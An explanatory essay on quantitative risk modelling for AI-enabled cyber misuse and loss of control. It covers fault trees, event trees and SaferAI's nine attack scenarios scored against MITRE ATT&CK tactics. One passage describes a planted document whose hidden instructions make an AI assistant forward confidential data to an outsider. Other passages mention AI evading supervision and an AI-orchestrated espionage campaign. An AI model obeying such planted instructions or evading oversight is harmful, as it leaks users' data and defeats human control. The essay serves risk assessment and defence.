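# Risk modelling for AI-enabled cyber misuse and loss of control

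## What a risk model is, and how it differs from a capability test

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how something could cause harm, with estimates of how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. Engineers build risk models for nuclear power stations and aircraft, and banks build them for financial losses. Researchers now build them for advanced AI systems too, and two prominent subjects are cyber misuse and loss of control. Cyber misuse is the use of AI by criminals or states to attack computer systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Risk modelling for AI is still new. European rules already call on developers of the most advanced models to use the best current methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what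 those methods are.

### Hazard, harm and three questions

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The paper separates hazard from risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. The paper's example is the ocean, which is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner but is very risky to cross in the rowboat and not very risky in the liner. With an AI system, the hazard may be a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, or a tendency, such as evading supervision. Harm is the resulting damage, measured in money, lives or another stated unit.

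To describe a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? What can happen is a scenario, a stated sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. To each scenario the analyst attaches a likelihood and a severity, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does.

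People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick disliked this shortcut because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $10,000 both multiply out to $10,000, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least each level of damage. Some recent AI work still uses the shortcut. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the harm. But it puts a range on each number and reports a spread of results, which answers most of Kaplan and Garrick's objection.

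Kaplan and Garrick treated the probability of something that has never happened as a degree of belief, and used a lottery to fix the scale. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. A frequency, by contrast, is a count from repeated trials. The distinction matters for AI because much of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation between events.

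### Trees, networks and simulation

Take an invented clinic that keeps its patient records on one computer system, with a backup copy.

An analyst drawing a fault tree starts from the unwanted event, here "the clinic loses its records for good this year", and works backward to the causes. The clinic loses its records only if it loses the live copy AND the backup fails. It loses the live copy if criminals encrypt it OR the disk breaks. Suppose the yearly chance of encryption is 8% and of a broken disk 2%, and that the backup fails one time in ten. The chance of losing the live copy is then 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or about 9.8%. The AND means multiplying this by the chance that the backup fails, so the clinic's chance of losing its records for good is 0.098 × 0.1, or just under 1% a year.

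An event tree runs forward from a trigger. Let the trigger be an intruder getting into one of the clinic's computers, which happens 0.4 times a year, or twice in five years. Security software stops the intruder 80% of the time. In the other 20% the intruder encrypts the live records, and then the backup either works (90%) or fails (10%). The tree has three endings, and with a cost for each they form a small set of triplets:

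| Scenario | Times per year | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops the intruder | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | $1,000 |
| Intruder encrypts the records, backup works | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.072 | $20,000 |
| Intruder encrypts the records, backup fails | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008 | $500,000 |

The average loss is $5,760 a year, though the loss in any actual year will be very different. Nearly 70% of the average comes from the last row, an event expected once in 125 years. The two kinds of tree can also be combined, since a separate fault tree for the backup could produce the 10% figure used in the event tree.

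Both calculations assume that the backup is no more likely to fail after a successful break-in than at any other time. That could easily be wrong, because an intruder who holds the administrator's password can switch off the security software and delete the backup. A Bayesian network can represent this link. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table showing how each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Suppose a quarter of intruders hold the password. The software fails against half of them and a tenth of the others, which is still 20% overall. The backup fails in 40% of cases where the intruder has the password and in no others, which is still 10% overall. The chance that both fail is now 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5% per intrusion, compared with 2% in the event tree, and the clinic should expect to lose its records once in 50 years. The analyst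 can also use the network to infer a cause from its effect. Once the software has failed, the chance that the intruder holds the password rises from 25% to 62.5%.

None of these inputs is known precisely. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from every range, recalculates the model and repeats this thousands of times. One draw for the clinic's event tree might have 0.2 intrusions a year, software that fails 30% of the time and a backup that fails 5% of the time, which gives 0.003 losses a year. Another might have 0.7 intrusions a year and failure rates of 25% and 20%, which gives 0.035 losses a year, more than ten times as many. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists simulation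 among the ways to cope with scarce data. This slightly overstates its value, since the method adds no data, and the paper also warns that poor input ranges produce poor output.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the first large use of the two trees. Its staff and their predecessors had wanted accident probabilities for years. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, a contractor in the 1960s put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. Officials found these numbers impossibly optimistic. They traced much of the error to failures that, like those caused by the clinic's stolen password, share a common cause. For example, two pumps might break down because the same crew maintained both badly.

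The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people and various consultants three years, estimated how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. This rate could not be measured directly, because reactors of the kind studied had run commercially for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. The study used event trees to identify thousands of possible accident paths. It then used fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system along a path would fail, from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error. The result was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

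Bartel recounts that a review committee in 1978 praised the study's method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and that its summary claimed too much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a kind of accident that the study had been the first to identify as important. One accident cannot confirm or refute the estimated rate of one in 20,000, but it does suggest that the study's account of how accidents happen was more useful than that estimate.

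### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a rule of the form "if the model passes this test, apply these safeguards". According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is the most common approach in AI developers' published safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the US aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The aviation standard limits the likelihood of a stated harm, whereas a capability threshold mainly indicates that a harm has become possible and often leaves out factors such as who the attackers are.

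A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A clinic, for example, might claim that its records are secure, cite a successful test of the backup as evidence, and then consider what would defeat the argument, such as an intruder with the administrator's password. A safety case resembles a risk model, but its writer starts from a conclusion and looks for sufficient support, whereas a risk modeller traces events from cause to damage. Touzet and colleagues worry that a persuasive argument for safety can leave plausible failures unexamined. They see the two as complementary, with the risk model's scenarios and estimates serving as evidence in the safety case.

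### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

The fullest statement of this argument for cyberattacks comes from two researchers at the technology company Cisco, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. In steps it runs roughly as follows:

1. A risk consists of a hazard, how often it leads to a harmful event, and how bad the consequences are.
2. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, shows how reliably a model performs those tasks in one particular set-up. That identifies a hazard and gives part of the answer on frequency.
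3. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. They are likelier to if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them get past defences.
4. Severity depends on who adopts it, on whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and on how many new attackers it brings in.
5. Adoption and severity can change while the score stays the same, so the score alone cannot fix the risk.

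Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Language models write such messages well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group saw a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Perhaps writing the email was never what held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow for another explanation, that criminals were slow to take up the tools. Figures from 2023 don't show what attackers do with the much stronger models of 2026. Under both explanations, though, a high capability score coexisted with a low rate of use.

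Test scores are still useful. Touzet and colleagues treat them as inputs to a risk model rather than as its output, which seems right. Thresholds can err in either direction. A company may restrict a model that few attackers would bother with, or it may clear a model on each capability separately when, as Murray and colleagues point out, several capabilities together would be cause for concern.

Defenders of capability thresholds point out that running a test takes much less work than building a risk model, that another team can repeat it, and that nobody has to guess a probability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept that risk is the better thing to measure in principle, but judge estimates of it too unreliable to decide a release. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know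 what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate. The paper recommends deciding how much risk is acceptable, using risk models to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then relying mainly on capability thresholds from day to day.

That division of labour is sensible, but it weakens the claim that thresholds need no guesswork. Anyone who sets the score at which safeguards start has already judged the risk below that score to be tolerable. A risk model makes that judgement explicit, so others can dispute it.

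### Two very different subjects

How well a risk model can do this depends on the material available to build it, which differs between cyber misuse and loss of control. Cyberattacks have human attackers, whose numbers and motives analysts can study, and a long record of incidents and losses. Analysts also have an agreed list of attack steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. They can therefore estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI, and then the uplift, the change when attackers use AI of a stated capability. Murray and colleagues started with cyber partly because it is well suited to quantification. However, data on harm caused by AI itself are scarce, and Jackson and colleagues caution that existing cyber frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

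Loss of control has no human attacker to study, no series of past cases from which to estimate a rate, and no agreed list of steps that would lead to it. Koessler and colleagues class it as a new risk rather than an increase in an existing one, so it has no baseline either. Any list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed putting unforeseen scenarios in a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that none of them has happened yet. That fact is weak evidence when the technology changes every few months.

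The reactor engineers of 1975 were also estimating the risk of an accident that had never happened, but they had the plant's design and failure records for its pumps and valves. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a measurement of propensity, which is how readily the system behaves in a given unwanted way when it is able to. Propensity measured in a laboratory may not hold once the system is in use.

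## Choosing which scenarios to model and in how much detail

For AI, Kaplan and Garrick's complete list of scenarios has no natural end, and Murray and colleagues found that quantifying a single detailed scenario could take experts up to a month of part-time work. Analysts therefore model a few scenarios and hope they represent the rest. They also have to decide how many steps to divide each scenario into. Both choices are made before any probabilities are estimated, and both affect the final figure.

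### From 560 combinations to nine

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose what to model. Most of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has published both a general method and a set of cyber models built with it. They first decided to count only economic harm, in US dollars. This excluded the injuries and deaths that cyberattacks can also cause, especially when they hit infrastructure.

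They then described each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For actors they used the operational capacity (OC) scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, OC2 operations by opportunistic professionals, OC3 operations by organised criminal groups, OC4 ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and OC5 top-priority operations by the most capable states. The scale ranks operations, so an "OC3 actor" is one that can carry out OC3 operations but nothing harder.

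Murray and colleagues took their targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, such as finance, health and energy. They started with seven types of vector found in real incidents, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overwhelming a website or network so that it stops working). They do not show how they reached their total of about 560 combinations, but multiplying five levels of actor by the 16 sectors on the American list and seven vectors gives exactly 560.

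Four rules, applied with advice from cybersecurity experts, cut the list down:

- Favour attacks that have been common in the past.
- Drop unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Keep only attacks in which AI should help noticeably, by raising the success rate, the number of attacks or the range of possible victims.
- Remove near-duplicates.

The team also replaced some of the original vectors with fuller descriptions, because a vector such as phishing is usually only one step in an attack. Nine scenarios remained.

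| | Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | Access broker | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing software; the broker sells the logins |
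| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | A flood of traffic from many machines |
| 5 | Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Entry through a flaw in internet-facing software, then encryption and theft of data |
| 6 | Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | As in 5 |
| 7 | Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Entry through office computers, then disruption of industrial controls |
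| 8 | Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | As in 7 |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Malware that keeps changing its form, then data theft |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The team designed them this way to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. But this choice leaves seven distinct kinds of attack, and none is aimed at transport or the emergency services, which made up one of the team's four groups of targets.

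The rule about expected help from AI is the most problematic of the four. An analyst who keeps only the attacks that AI is expected to make worse cannot use them to estimate how much AI helps attackers in general. AI's effect is also hard to predict. In two of the nine finished models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with 2025 AI than without it, although the team thinks quirks in the estimates explain part of the drop.

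### Starting from the AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. It sorts the system's "aspects" into four categories: capabilities, such as reasoning and autonomy; knowledge of dangerous fields; affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act; and impact domains, meaning the parts of human life or nature that could be harmed.

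Assessors work through the aspects one at a time, holding the others fixed. They imagine each at the highest level plausible for the system and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from both competence and incompetence. A system might help someone attack a power grid because it plans well, or mismanage a nuclear plant because it misunderstands cause and effect. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects, since two that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

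Each scenario then gets a likelihood band and a severity band. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over the assessment period. "Severe" harm starts at 700 deaths or $7 billion in damage. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a severe event in the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 band is at level 5, and the same event in the next likelihood band up is at level 6.

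Bands suit a subject in which nobody can defend a precise figure, but they are very coarse. The "devastating" band runs from 40,000 deaths to 3.5 million. The summary reports the highest risk level found rather than a sum, so ten scenarios at level 5 give the same result as one. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level so that averaging does not hide the worst cases, and they separately count scenarios by likelihood and severity.

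This approach can find harms that SaferAI's grid would miss. In one of their examples, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its knowledge base. Someone plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later forwards confidential data to an outsider. On SaferAI's grid, AI is the attacker's tool, so an analyst could easily overlook cases where AI is the weak point. Accidents don't appear on the grid because they have no attacker.

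In return, SaferAI's approach draws attention to details that a list of system aspects can leave vague: how many criminal groups exist, how often they attack, what they earn and what they would do without AI. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate the total risk from a system rather than the change from a baseline. They accept less depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach can leave modellers with an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

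The grid is much less useful for loss of control, because two of the four rules need past cases or a baseline, and loss of control has neither. The list of aspects includes autonomy and situational awareness (roughly, a system's grasp of its own circumstances), so an assessor has to consider them. But its most detailed entries are only examples, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that ready-made categories can limit what an assessor imagines. An assessor could sensibly start with a broad pass through the aspects, then model the few worst-looking scenarios in detail.

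### How much of the risk the scenarios cover

Coverage is the share of the total risk that falls within the modelled scenarios. The share of combinations modelled is a poor measure of it, because one combination may cost billions of dollars a year and another may never happen. That share also depends on how finely the analyst divides the sectors. Nine out of 560 combinations is 1.6%, but if the analyst first merges the 16 sectors into four groups, there are only 140 combinations, and nine of those is 6.4%.

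If the modelled scenarios add up to a loss of L a year and their coverage is c, the total risk is L / c. If the nine scenarios came to $10 billion a year, the total would be $25 billion with coverage of 40% and $100 billion with coverage of 10%. Nobody knows c, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity. They report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

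The sum across the modelled scenarios is a lower bound only if their estimates are not too high and the scenarios do not overlap. In scenario 3, an access broker sells logins, and Murray and colleagues count the buyers' ransomware attacks using those logins as part of the broker's harm. If the figures for scenarios 5 and 6 also included attacks that began with a bought login, the sum would count those losses twice.

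The lower bound holds for the level of risk but not for uplift. Adding an omitted scenario cannot lower total risk, because no scenario has negative risk. But it can lower total uplift if AI makes that attack less profitable or helps defenders more than attackers. The increases in nine scenarios could therefore add up to more than the overall increase in cyber risk.

Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing countermeasures but poorly suited to setting thresholds. They are right when a company wants to show that it is under a limit, but a sound lower bound can still show that a company is over one. Murray and colleagues suggest converting a limit on total risk into a limit for each modelled scenario. This would work if they knew how much of the total each scenario represents, but that depends on the unknown c.

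### Old attacks and a twelve-month horizon

Choosing scenarios by historical precedent also skews the omissions towards new kinds of attack, as Murray and colleagues concede. Experts had suggested scenarios in which everything is new, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-enabled worm. Murray and colleagues argue that such scenarios will probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

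The preference for old attacks comes partly from the method, which forecasts by multiplying a baseline number of attackers and attempts. For an attack that has never happened, those numbers are zero, so multiplying them gives no useful forecast. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, where the analyst would have to estimate absolute numbers without a past rate to start from. They say that threats nobody has yet imagined require a different kind of model.

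The reply dates from December 2025, so its twelve months are nearly over. Some evidence supports it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Although the orchestration was new, the campaign fits scenario 9, espionage by capable attackers. New methods can evidently appear within existing categories, so the steps of a model may go out of date sooner than its list of scenarios.

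Jackson and colleagues pointed out in September 2026 that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. This means nobody can test the nine scenarios simply by counting how many of the year's AI-assisted attacks fit them. Jackson and colleagues also doubt that one representative attack chain can cover even a year's risk, because attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month.

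Whatever the year's losses turn out to be, the reply is incomplete because Murray and colleagues do not estimate how large the "small part" is. Rarity alone would not make it small, because one new kind of attack that spread widely could cost more than a year of ordinary phishing. The reply also covers only twelve months, so it is a fair defence of risk models that are rebuilt every year but a weak one for decisions that cannot be reversed. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, cannot recall them a year later.

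### How finely to divide a scenario

Murray and colleagues give several reasons for dividing an attack into small steps. Experts can judge whether an email will get past the filter more easily than whether the attackers will get in, which requires weighing many things at once. Narrow steps are easier to match to AI benchmarks, which mostly test narrow skills. Separate steps also show where attackers tend to get stuck, which helps defenders decide what to protect.

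Splitting a step into separate routes also has a drawback, because the estimate then counts only the routes the analyst has listed. An expert who estimates the step as a whole can allow for routes that nobody has written down.

In the earlier clinic example, an expert might put the chance of an attacker getting into the network at 30% per attempt. The analyst might then split this step into two routes, a deceptive email that works 12% of the time and an unpatched flaw that works 8% of the time. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.88 × 0.92), or 19%. This is more than a third lower than the expert's estimate, and it lowers the estimated risk from the whole attack by the same proportion, because the model multiplies this probability by those of the later steps.

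The difference might be due to a supplier's login, a stolen laptop or a bribed employee. A modeller can allow for such routes with a "leak" term, the chance that something unlisted works. Here the leak would have to be 13.5% to bring the total back to 30%, which is higher than the chance of success for either listed route. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not included every path, but set the leak to zero for simplicity.

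The omission also distorts uplift. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of the email route to 24% and changes nothing else:

| Model of the step | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed routes only | 19.0% | 30.1% | 1.58 |
| Two listed routes and a 13.5% leak | 30.0% | 39.5% | 1.32 |

Leaving out the other routes makes the risk look too low and AI's effect on it look too large. If AI mainly helped with the omitted routes, its effect would look too small instead.

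Splitting a step into smaller ones causes a different problem when experts imagine different attacks. One expert might picture a carefully written email to a single manager, with a 90% chance of passing the filter and a 20% chance of fooling its reader. Another might picture a crude message to the whole staff, with a 20% chance of passing the filter and a 90% chance that somebody falls for it. Both would put the whole step at 18%. But if the analyst averages their answers for each smaller step, both averages are 55%, and multiplying them gives about 30% for the whole step.

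SaferAI's simulation avoids this problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert. But the averages for the separate steps can still mislead. A defender looking at the two 55% averages would see no obvious bottleneck, even though each expert had described an attack with a clear one.

Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when an expert can reasonably estimate it, or when data exist on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. For instance, they keep "initial access" whole for the most capable attackers, because those attackers' methods vary widely and are often unknown. They also chose not to map every path through one typical company network, since no single network can represent all the others and data at that level are sparse.

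Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that current data justify much detail. Extra parameters can make a model look more accurate while leaving it more sensitive to weak guesses. They also add more pairs that might rise and fall together, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Detail also takes up experts' time, which leaves less for other scenarios. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

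As an easy safeguard, the analyst can ask the expert to estimate the whole step first and then its parts. If the answers differ, as 30% and 19% do for the clinic, the expert may have had a supplier's login in mind or may have guessed too high. The analyst can ask which it was before settling on either number.

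## Modelling a cyberattack as a chain of steps

Once an analyst has chosen a scenario and divided it into steps, four numbers are enough to estimate the expected harm. Murray and colleagues use one equation for all nine of their cyber scenarios:

expected annual harm = N × A × P × H

N is the number of actors who carry out this kind of attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attempt. Five gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed one time in ten and do $50,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $500,000 a year. N and A are separate because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster, and an analyst would look for different evidence of each.

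An "attempt" has to mean the same thing in A as in P. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They assume that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, which would mean about 160,000 attempts per person per year, so the count presumably includes every scan and every email. Their own model counts only attempts to enter a network where the attacker has already found a weakness. Either definition works if the success rate refers to the same attempts, but combining the count of 493 million with the success rate for these later attempts would give an answer thousands of times too large. For loss of control, an analyst would first have to define an attempt.

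### FAIR, the older method for a single firm

The equation closely resembles Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an older method that firms use to estimate the yearly cost of their own cyber risk. The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes its standards. FAIR multiplies how often losses occur by how large they are. To get the frequency of losses, it multiplies the frequency of "threat events", in which somebody acts against the firm, by "vulnerability", which in FAIR means the probability that such an event leads to a loss. *The FAIR Risk Ontology*, a textbook chapter on the method, splits these factors further. Vulnerability, for example, depends on the attacker's capability and on how difficult the target is to attack.

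The clinic from the earlier examples can be modelled this way. It has 0.4 intrusions a year, and its security software fails to stop 20% of them, so it suffers 0.08 losses a year. A loss is $20,000 when the backup works, which happens nine times in ten, and $500,000 when it fails, so the average is $68,000. FAIR therefore gives an expected loss of $5,440 a year. This is $320 less than the event tree's $5,760 because the analyst counted only encryption as a loss, which leaves out the cost of dealing with intruders whom the software stopped.

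In Murray and colleagues' equation, N × A corresponds to the frequency of threat events in FAIR, P to vulnerability and H to the size of the loss. The main difference is that a FAIR analyst usually counts attacks on one firm, while Murray and colleagues count attacks on all victims worldwide.

The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) separates controls that make losses rarer from controls that make them smaller. The clinic's security software is the first kind and its backup is the second. In a chain of steps, though, a backup can also make losses rarer, because it may defeat the attack outright instead of only cutting the cost of recovery, so the modeller has to avoid counting its effect twice.

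### Fourteen goals

To estimate P, Murray and colleagues use the 14 tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve, and a technique is a way of achieving it. There are now 15 tactics, because in April MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

The last column of this table gives each tactic's chance of success in the baseline model of ransomware against small and medium firms.

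| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | 100% |
| Resource Development | Obtain tools and other resources | 100% |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | 60% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 50% |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Left out |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | 70% |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Left out |
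| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Left out |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out | 85% |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the network | 65% |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% |
| Command and Control | Communicate with the compromised machines | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 85% |
| Impact | Disrupt or destroy systems and data | 80% |

The main alternative was an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's objective and branches into the possible routes to it through a particular network. A typical network is hard to find, and Murray and colleagues judged that a tree might also need more estimates than experts could supply. The tactics suit both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one. They also divide an attack more finely than the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The tactics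 seem the right choice for estimating losses across thousands of firms. A firm deciding which of its servers to isolate would learn more from an attack tree, because the tactics don't describe its network's layout.

The tactics do not have a fixed order, and attackers may return to the same one several times. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic in an attack. The 65% for Lateral Movement could therefore represent three separate moves that each succeed about 87% of the time. They admit this is a lot for an expert to hold in mind.

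Modellers leave a tactic out if the attack could still succeed without it. For example, one security firm found Persistence in 82% of ransomware attacks in 2022, but attackers who finish within a day don't need it. Modellers also leave a tactic out when other steps already cover it. If antivirus software catches an intruder, the attack has already failed at Execution, so a separate Defense Evasion step would count the same failure twice. If that extra step had a 70% chance of success, it would wrongly lower the estimate for the whole attack by 30%.

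The analyst gives a tactic a probability of 100% when an attempt could not have begun without it. Attackers who never find a weakness or never obtain their tools make fewer attempts, so their failure lowers A instead of P. Multiplying by 100% does not change the result, but including the step keeps it visible. The drawback is that a probability of 100% cannot rise, so if AI improves reconnaissance, the analyst has to remember to show the benefit elsewhere, for example as a higher chance of Initial Access.

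### AND, OR and CHOICE

The analyst has to divide some tactics into techniques and then state how the techniques combine. Murray and colleagues use three rules for this. The table applies them to the two ways into the clinic's systems, a deceptive email that works 12% of the time and an unpatched flaw that works 8% of the time.

| Rule | When it applies | Formula for two parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
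| AND | The attacker needs both | p₁ × p₂ | 1% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 19% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ | 10% |

With more than two parts, AND multiplies all the probabilities, OR multiplies all the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1, and CHOICE adds a term for each part. Murray and colleagues give formulas for AND and OR but describe CHOICE only in words. The weighted average in the table is the natural way to express it, with w₁ and w₂ as the chances that the attacker picks each route. These weights add up to 1, and the example sets both to one half. An attacker who knew that the email worked better would always pick it and succeed 12% of the time.

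The same two estimates give 19% under OR and 10% under CHOICE, so the rule can matter as much as the estimates. The OR formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If a failed email alerts the clinic's staff and they patch the flaw before the attacker tries it, the attacker has in effect had only one try, and CHOICE is more accurate.

### Ransomware against small and medium firms

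Murray and colleagues publish one baseline model in full. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger organisation. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10 million to $50 million and reasonable basic security. The groups encrypt a victim's data and steal a copy, so they can demand money both for unlocking the data and for not publishing it.

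All the steps combine by AND. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have worked, which is what allows the analyst to multiply them:

P = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

So 6.4% of attempts succeed, or about one in 16. If an attack involved only the five hardest steps, 10.9% would succeed. Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration each have an 85% or 90% chance of success, but together they stop more than 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

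The other inputs are ten groups, 200 attempts per group per year and $815,000 of harm per success, of which $650,000 is for recovery, including lost business, and $165,000 is for ransom. The groups therefore make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 128 succeed, causing an annual loss of about $104 million. Murray and colleagues round the harm per success to $0.8 million and report an annual loss of $102 million.

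The ransom figure is an average over all victims, including those who refuse to pay. About 30% pay, and their average payment is $550,000, so the average ransom loss per victim is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000. Payment therefore belongs in H rather than in P, even though criminals would see an attack without a payment as a failure. If payment were a step in P, the five hardest steps and payment would have a combined probability of 3.3%. Including the four easier steps would lower this to 1.9%, or 38 paid ransoms a year. Those 38 victims lose $1.2 million each, or $46 million in total. The other 90 victims pay no ransom but still spend $58 million rebuilding their systems, so a model with payment in the chain would leave out more than half of the harm.

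Small changes to several steps compound. Suppose the probability of success at each of the first three uncertain steps rises by ten percentage points, to 70% for Initial Access, 60% for Execution and 80% for Privilege Escalation. Their product rises from 0.21 to 0.336, a factor of 1.6, and the annual loss rises in the same proportion, to $167 million. Six more criminal groups would increase the loss by the same amount.

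The steps can increase the loss only by a limited amount, though, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Making Execution certain would double the loss, and making every step certain would multiply it by about 16. The numbers of groups and attempts have no such limit.

The equation requires averages, but the $104 million comes from multiplying the most likely values. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are between 1 and 40 groups, most likely 10. A common rule of thumb for the average of such a lopsided range is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which gives 13.5 groups and an annual loss of $141 million. Murray and colleagues say that their figure is a simple multiplication, and for their main results they run simulations over the whole ranges, which avoids this problem.

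### Where the baseline numbers come from

Cyber misuse has base rates, but they are rougher than they appear in the equation. Criminals publicise only their successful attacks. Victims often don't report attacks, and can report only the ones they notice. Murray and colleagues could not find a count of how many attacks a ransomware group attempts.

They made three indirect estimates instead. The first is about 150 attempts a year, the number a group's working time would allow. The second is about 400, the number a group would have to make if it needed one paid ransom a month to keep going. The third is about 350, which assumes that each of ten members has three or four successes a year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

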